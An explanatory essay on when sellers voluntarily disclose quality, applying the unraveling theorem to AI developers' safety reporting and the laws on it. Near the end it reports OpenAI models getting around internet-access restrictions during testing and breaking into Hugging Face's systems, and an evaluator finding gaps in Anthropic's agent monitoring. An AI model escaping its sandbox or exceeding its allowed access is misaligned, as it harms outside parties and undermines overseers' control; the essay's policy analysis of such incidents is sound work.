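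When senders could show all their balls, they showed only 66% of them when they had one and 63% when they had three. In theory, they could hide Ds but should still have shown at least 78% and 73%. These figures come from the last 15 rounds, so senders were still hiding balls after a good deal of feedback. One likely reason is that the evidence here is noisy. A receiver who puts the chance of red at 64% when it should be 50% will still see a red urn half the time, so a single round does little to expose the mistake.

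When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost stopped concealing. They showed 95% to 100% of the number allowed, but chose their best balls. If an A scores 4 and a D scores 1, a ball picked at random scores 2.5 on average. When senders could show one ball out of ten, the balls they showed averaged 3.63.

Receivers understood this only in part. If the sender has one ball and shows an A, the chance of a red urn is 82%, and receivers said 82% on average. If the sender has 50 balls, at least one will almost certainly be an A even if the urn is yellow, so a receiver facing a fully selective sender should say about 50%. Receivers said 64%. A little of that optimism was justified, because some senders did not pick their best balls when the urn was yellow. In the two treatments that Farina and colleagues describe most closely, 9% and 17% of senders were "deception averse" in this way.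 They often showed their worst balls, which cost them money.

These results weaken the case for a simple mandate. A rule that senders must show K balls would change almost nothing when N is large, since senders already show K. When N equals K, the rule could do harm, because a deception-averse sender who has drawn an A from a yellow urn may hide it to avoid misleading, and the rule would force the sender to show it. Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule and found that it could help or harm. They doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selection, because selection is harder to detect than silence.

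### Labels, grade cards and films

American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 led to compulsory labels on most foods. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after the change, using label information and supermarket scanner data. Before the mandate, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as the first rounds of unraveling would predict. But unraveling had stopped early, since fat content still varied widely among the dressings without labels. After labels became mandatory, Mathios found, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

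If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabeled dressing, the fattiest ones would not have lost sales when labels became mandatory. The drop in sales therefore counts against full unraveling, but it does not show that shoppers were naive. Suppose the cost of labeling keeps products of quality 1 and 2 unlabeled, and buyers understand this and value both at 1.5. A mandate then lowers the value buyers place on the worse product to 1 and raises the value they place on the better one to 2, even though nobody had made a mistake.

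Besides changing labels, the law banned health claims for foods above a certain fat content, as Mathios notes in *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice*, a study of cooking oils. A fatty product could lose sales because shoppers saw the fat figure or because its maker had to drop a claim, and it is hard to tell which from a before-and-after comparison.

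Restaurant hygiene grades come closer to the conditions of the theorem, because posting a grade card costs almost nothing and an inspector has already produced the evidence. Los Angeles County began issuing letter-grade cards in 1998. Some of its cities required restaurants to post them, while others left the choice to the restaurant. Jin and colleagues observe that many restaurants did not post their grades unless they had to. Naive customers could explain this, as could customers who did not know the cards existed and so would not notice a missing one. Disclosure costs and missing evidence cannot explain much of it.

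The best-known claim about these cards is that grading cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) reached that estimate in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, but it has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Admissions then fell in neighboring counties too, even though they had not changed their grading. The evidence that restaurants withhold poor grades does not depend on the hospital data, but the 20% figure should no longer count in favor of mandates.

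Film studios normally show a new film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they refuse, which the trade calls a cold opening. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films. Studios tended to withhold the worse ones, and films that opened cold earned 10% to 30% more at the United States box office than comparable films shown to critics. Audiences were also disappointed, which suggests that some had not taken the missing reviews as a warning.

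The study's main weakness is that studios do not choose cold openings at random. A studio may withhold a film from critics because it expects a loyal audience that ignores reviews. Such a film would have done well either way, but a statistical comparison will attribute its success to the cold opening unless it accounts for everything the studio knew.

Sellers in other markets also disclose selectively. Jin and colleagues mention universities that publicize only the rankings in which they did well. Farina and colleagues cite a study of mutual fund companies, which advertise their better-performing funds. When Dranove and Jin reviewed the research in 2010, they took the lack of full unraveling as given, and asked why sellers stay silent and whether governments should then require disclosure.

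### What market data cannot separate

In both experiments and markets, senders with good news disclose it almost every time, while those with middling or bad news disclose much less often. The experiments also show that this can happen when disclosure is free and every sender has evidence. They do not measure how much of the silence in any real market comes from naive buyers. Most of the subjects were students playing an unfamiliar game for about an hour, whereas a buyer in a market may have years of experience or may pay an expert to be skeptical.

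Records of who disclosed are not enough to answer that question because, as in the threshold models, sellers can fail to disclose for different reasons. A company might have left the label off its dressing because it did not want to pay for testing and new packaging, had never measured the fat content, or expected shoppers not to notice.

A better test compares what buyers pay for silent products with what those products turn out to be worth, since only naive buyers overpay on average. If buyers are naive, a mandate should lower demand for previously silent products as a group, not just for the worst of them. Mathios's result for the fattiest dressings doesn't show whether they are, because sales of those dressings would fall whether or not buyers were naive. The disappointed film audiences are closer to the evidence needed, since people who had correctly discounted a film for its missing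 reviews would not, on average, have been disappointed.

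## What the result implies for AI safety reporting

When the theorem is applied to AI, the developer is the sender and the safety of its model is the type. The evidence is the developer's test results, which usually appear in a system card, a document about a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The receivers are customers, investors and governments. If the 1981 assumptions held, they could infer that a developer who published nothing had the least safe model.

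Few writers on AI use the theorem by name. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) do so in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* They expect unraveling to be incomplete because suppliers can publicize favorable benchmarks and say little about limitations and safety risks. In their experiment, people could hand a task, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems. Participants who knew nothing about each system's quality used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing accuracy scores helped participants avoid the bad systems. But the researchers decided what participants saw, so the experiment did not test whether developers would volunteer the scores.

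The theorem also assumes that the sender knows the type, but an AI developer may not. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that there was a low risk of a model helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky led the work on that policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages severe risks.

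Receivers also disagree about what counts as good news. A test showing that a model is very good at finding software flaws may attract customers but alarm governments, so a developer with both audiences may prefer to be vague. Receivers must be able to act on their suspicions, too. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug without trial results, so a drug maker that withholds them loses the whole market. If a government has no power to block an AI model, the developer loses nothing when the government assumes the worst about it.

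### The disclosure record

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measure of what developers disclose, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the indicators significantly and added companies. Still, some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

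Much of the index covers topics other than safety, such as training data and economic impact. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the answers will score too high.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent, whereas in the theorem the best company would gain by being more transparent than the rest. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may notice missing information more often than consumers do. If so, their high scores would fit the theorem, but companies also scored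 higher when they put more effort into the index.

Two releases in 2025 show gaps in safety reporting. Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives credit for transparency, so a company that discloses little will tend to get a low grade however safe its models are. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. All three were among the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their grades therefore don't establish that silent developers have the worst safety practices.

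Silence proves that a developer is the worst type only if all the better types disclose their results. Suppose that half of all developers have safe models, and that 40% of the safe developers and 60% of the unsafe ones withhold their results. A silent developer then has a 40% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for developers in general. How much a developer discloses can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to safety. Among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

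### The case for voluntary reporting

Karnofsky makes an argument close to unraveling, although he does not cite the theorem. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The policy does not force the reports to be good, but Karnofsky thinks outsiders will compare them with other companies' reports, so if other developers make similar commitments and Anthropic's reports are good, the others will feel pressure to improve theirs. He says the pressure depends on how worried people are about AI risk, much as senders in the theorem disclose only because receivers will act on silence.

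Karnofsky works for a company that would benefit if customers rewarded good reports. But he does not think competition is enough, and agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

Karnofsky also describes how severe consequences can distort a developer's findings. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have required the company to pause development. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked those capabilities, although he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company gave this incentive as a reason for changing the policy. A law that imposed heavy penalties for bad results would create the same pressure. This is a reason to be careful about the consequences a law attaches to bad results, but it applies less to a law that only requires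 developers to publish their results.

A duty to publish test results could still discourage testing, as it does in the economic models where outsiders cannot see whether a firm has tested. The risk is probably greatest for tests that a developer does not need for its own purposes. A company has to know whether its model writes working code before selling it as a coding tool, but it can sell the same model without knowing whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

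Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. The disclosure-cost model supports this, since a $1 million report is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but may be unaffordable for a ten-person startup. But a law can exempt small developers, as California's does for most of its duties.

Erlei and colleagues provide some support for Grossman's worry that mandates produce noise. One group of their participants saw both measures of each system's quality. They avoided bad systems but handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with always using them. The researchers suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex ones. But two measures are not much to take in, and participants may just have disliked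 the risk of relying on AI.

### The case for mandates

The main difficulty with voluntary reporting is that outsiders do not know which tests a developer ran. In Milgrom's terms, they do not know how many pieces of data the developer has. Even the reported tests can mislead. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (FAR.AI) points out that a model can be tested before or after its developer adds safeguards.

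Testing a model only with its safeguards does not show what someone could do after getting around them. If it is tested only without safeguards, a well-guarded model can look dangerous. The paper found that companies rarely do both and often report results too vaguely to guide policy. It recommends requiring developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

A developer can also omit the date of a test, which matters if the model has changed since. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders who hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing. If proving an observation's age takes any money or effort, only senders with recent enough observations do so, and receivers cannot tell how old the other observations are.

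Safety claims are also hard to verify. A buyer can weigh Grossman's diamond, but no instrument measures whether a model will deceive its users. A developer also cannot offer a refund for a catastrophe, as a jeweler can for a diamond that weighs less than claimed. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies a lack of reporting standards as another barrier, since results reported in different forms are hard to compare.

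A developer might withhold evidence because it is valuable to rivals, so readers might be wrong to assume that anything withheld is bad news about safety. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes differential disclosure, in which developers share different information with different audiences, so a regulator could see evidence that is kept from rivals.

Finally, the people a model harms may not be its customers. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers have less reason to pay for safety if they expect others to suffer such harm.

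In the disclosure-cost model, many more developers can stay silent when customers pay for only part of an AI model's safety. If customers pay for a share s, a developer at the threshold t earns the same by disclosing, st − c, as by staying silent, st/2, so t is 2c/s instead of 2c. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, reducing s from 1 to 0.25 raises t from 0.2 to 0.8, so four in five developers stay silent instead of one in five.

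Reporting to investors has a similar limit. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) takes American securities regulation and its rules on cybersecurity incidents as a model. But those rules cover what matters to investors, who may ignore harm to outsiders unless it is likely to cost the company money.

Developers sometimes volunteer bad news. A commentary in Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic credit for disclosing recent failures of their AI agents, but objects that nothing guarantees they will disclose the next failure. It also notes that the companies did not detect the incidents when they happened. Developers cannot disclose information they do not have, even if they are required to.

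### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have rules on safety reporting for the most advanced models:

- **California:** SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
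- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois:** SB 315, enacted in 2026, adds a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.
- **European Union:** The AI Act imposes binding duties, and developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories with the most capable models send safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that the code also calls for independent external evaluators.

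These rules would now cover some of the gaps in the 2025 record. California requires the report when the developer releases the model, so a large developer could not publish it weeks later. But the law identifies frontier models by training compute, which is one of the things companies disclose least, so outsiders may be unable to check a developer's claim that a model falls outside the law.

Support for such laws extends beyond campaigners for strict AI regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

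### Which tool addresses which failure

A duty to state what was not tested would help outsiders who cannot count the tests. California requires developers to summarize the assessments they make under their own frameworks, so a developer can leave a test out of its framework and never mention it. A list of omissions would expose the gap, but it would not necessarily lead anyone to run the test, because reporting that a test was not run does not reveal anything bad about the model itself. If the missing test matters enough, the law has to require it.

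Standard questions make omissions visible and results easier to compare. The European code requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This prevents a developer from choosing only the risks on which its model does well. But a fixed list can miss new dangers, and developers still have considerable freedom in how they test for the listed risks.

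An outside assessor can check a developer's claims against confidential evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the evidence. The assessor can also find problems that a disclosure duty would not reveal because the developer doesn't know about them. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

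The value of an assessment depends on the assessors' access. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information, but assessors would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The narrower Illinois audit checks whether a developer complied with the law, so a developer could pass by following an inadequate framework.

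Unraveling may work better for access than for test results, because outsiders can easily see whether a developer lets assessors in. Anthropic's chief executive committed to hosting assessors, and OpenAI's then did the same. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. This resembles the first rounds of unraveling, but promises are easy to make, and developers can still limit what assessors see.

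The theorem assumes that sellers' disclosures are truthful. Penalties for false statements deter developers from lying, but they do not make a silent developer disclose what it knows. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Separately, the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

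Incident reporting and whistleblower protection address doubt about what a developer knows. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, which makes it harder for managers to claim ignorance. What developers must report as an incident depends on how the law defines one. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach triggered a duty to report under the three state laws.

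### Federal proposals to override state law

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. KPMG (2026) warns that state laws could face challenges under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's national policy framework for AI.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would block state rules for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft includes federal requirements for transparency and incident reporting, rather than leaving reporting to developers, and provisions for independent verification organizations. In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill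 on federal oversight of frontier AI, which went to committee.

Senators were working on a separate bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block a model would let the government act when a developer stays silent. But the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and as of early December Congress had not overridden the state laws.
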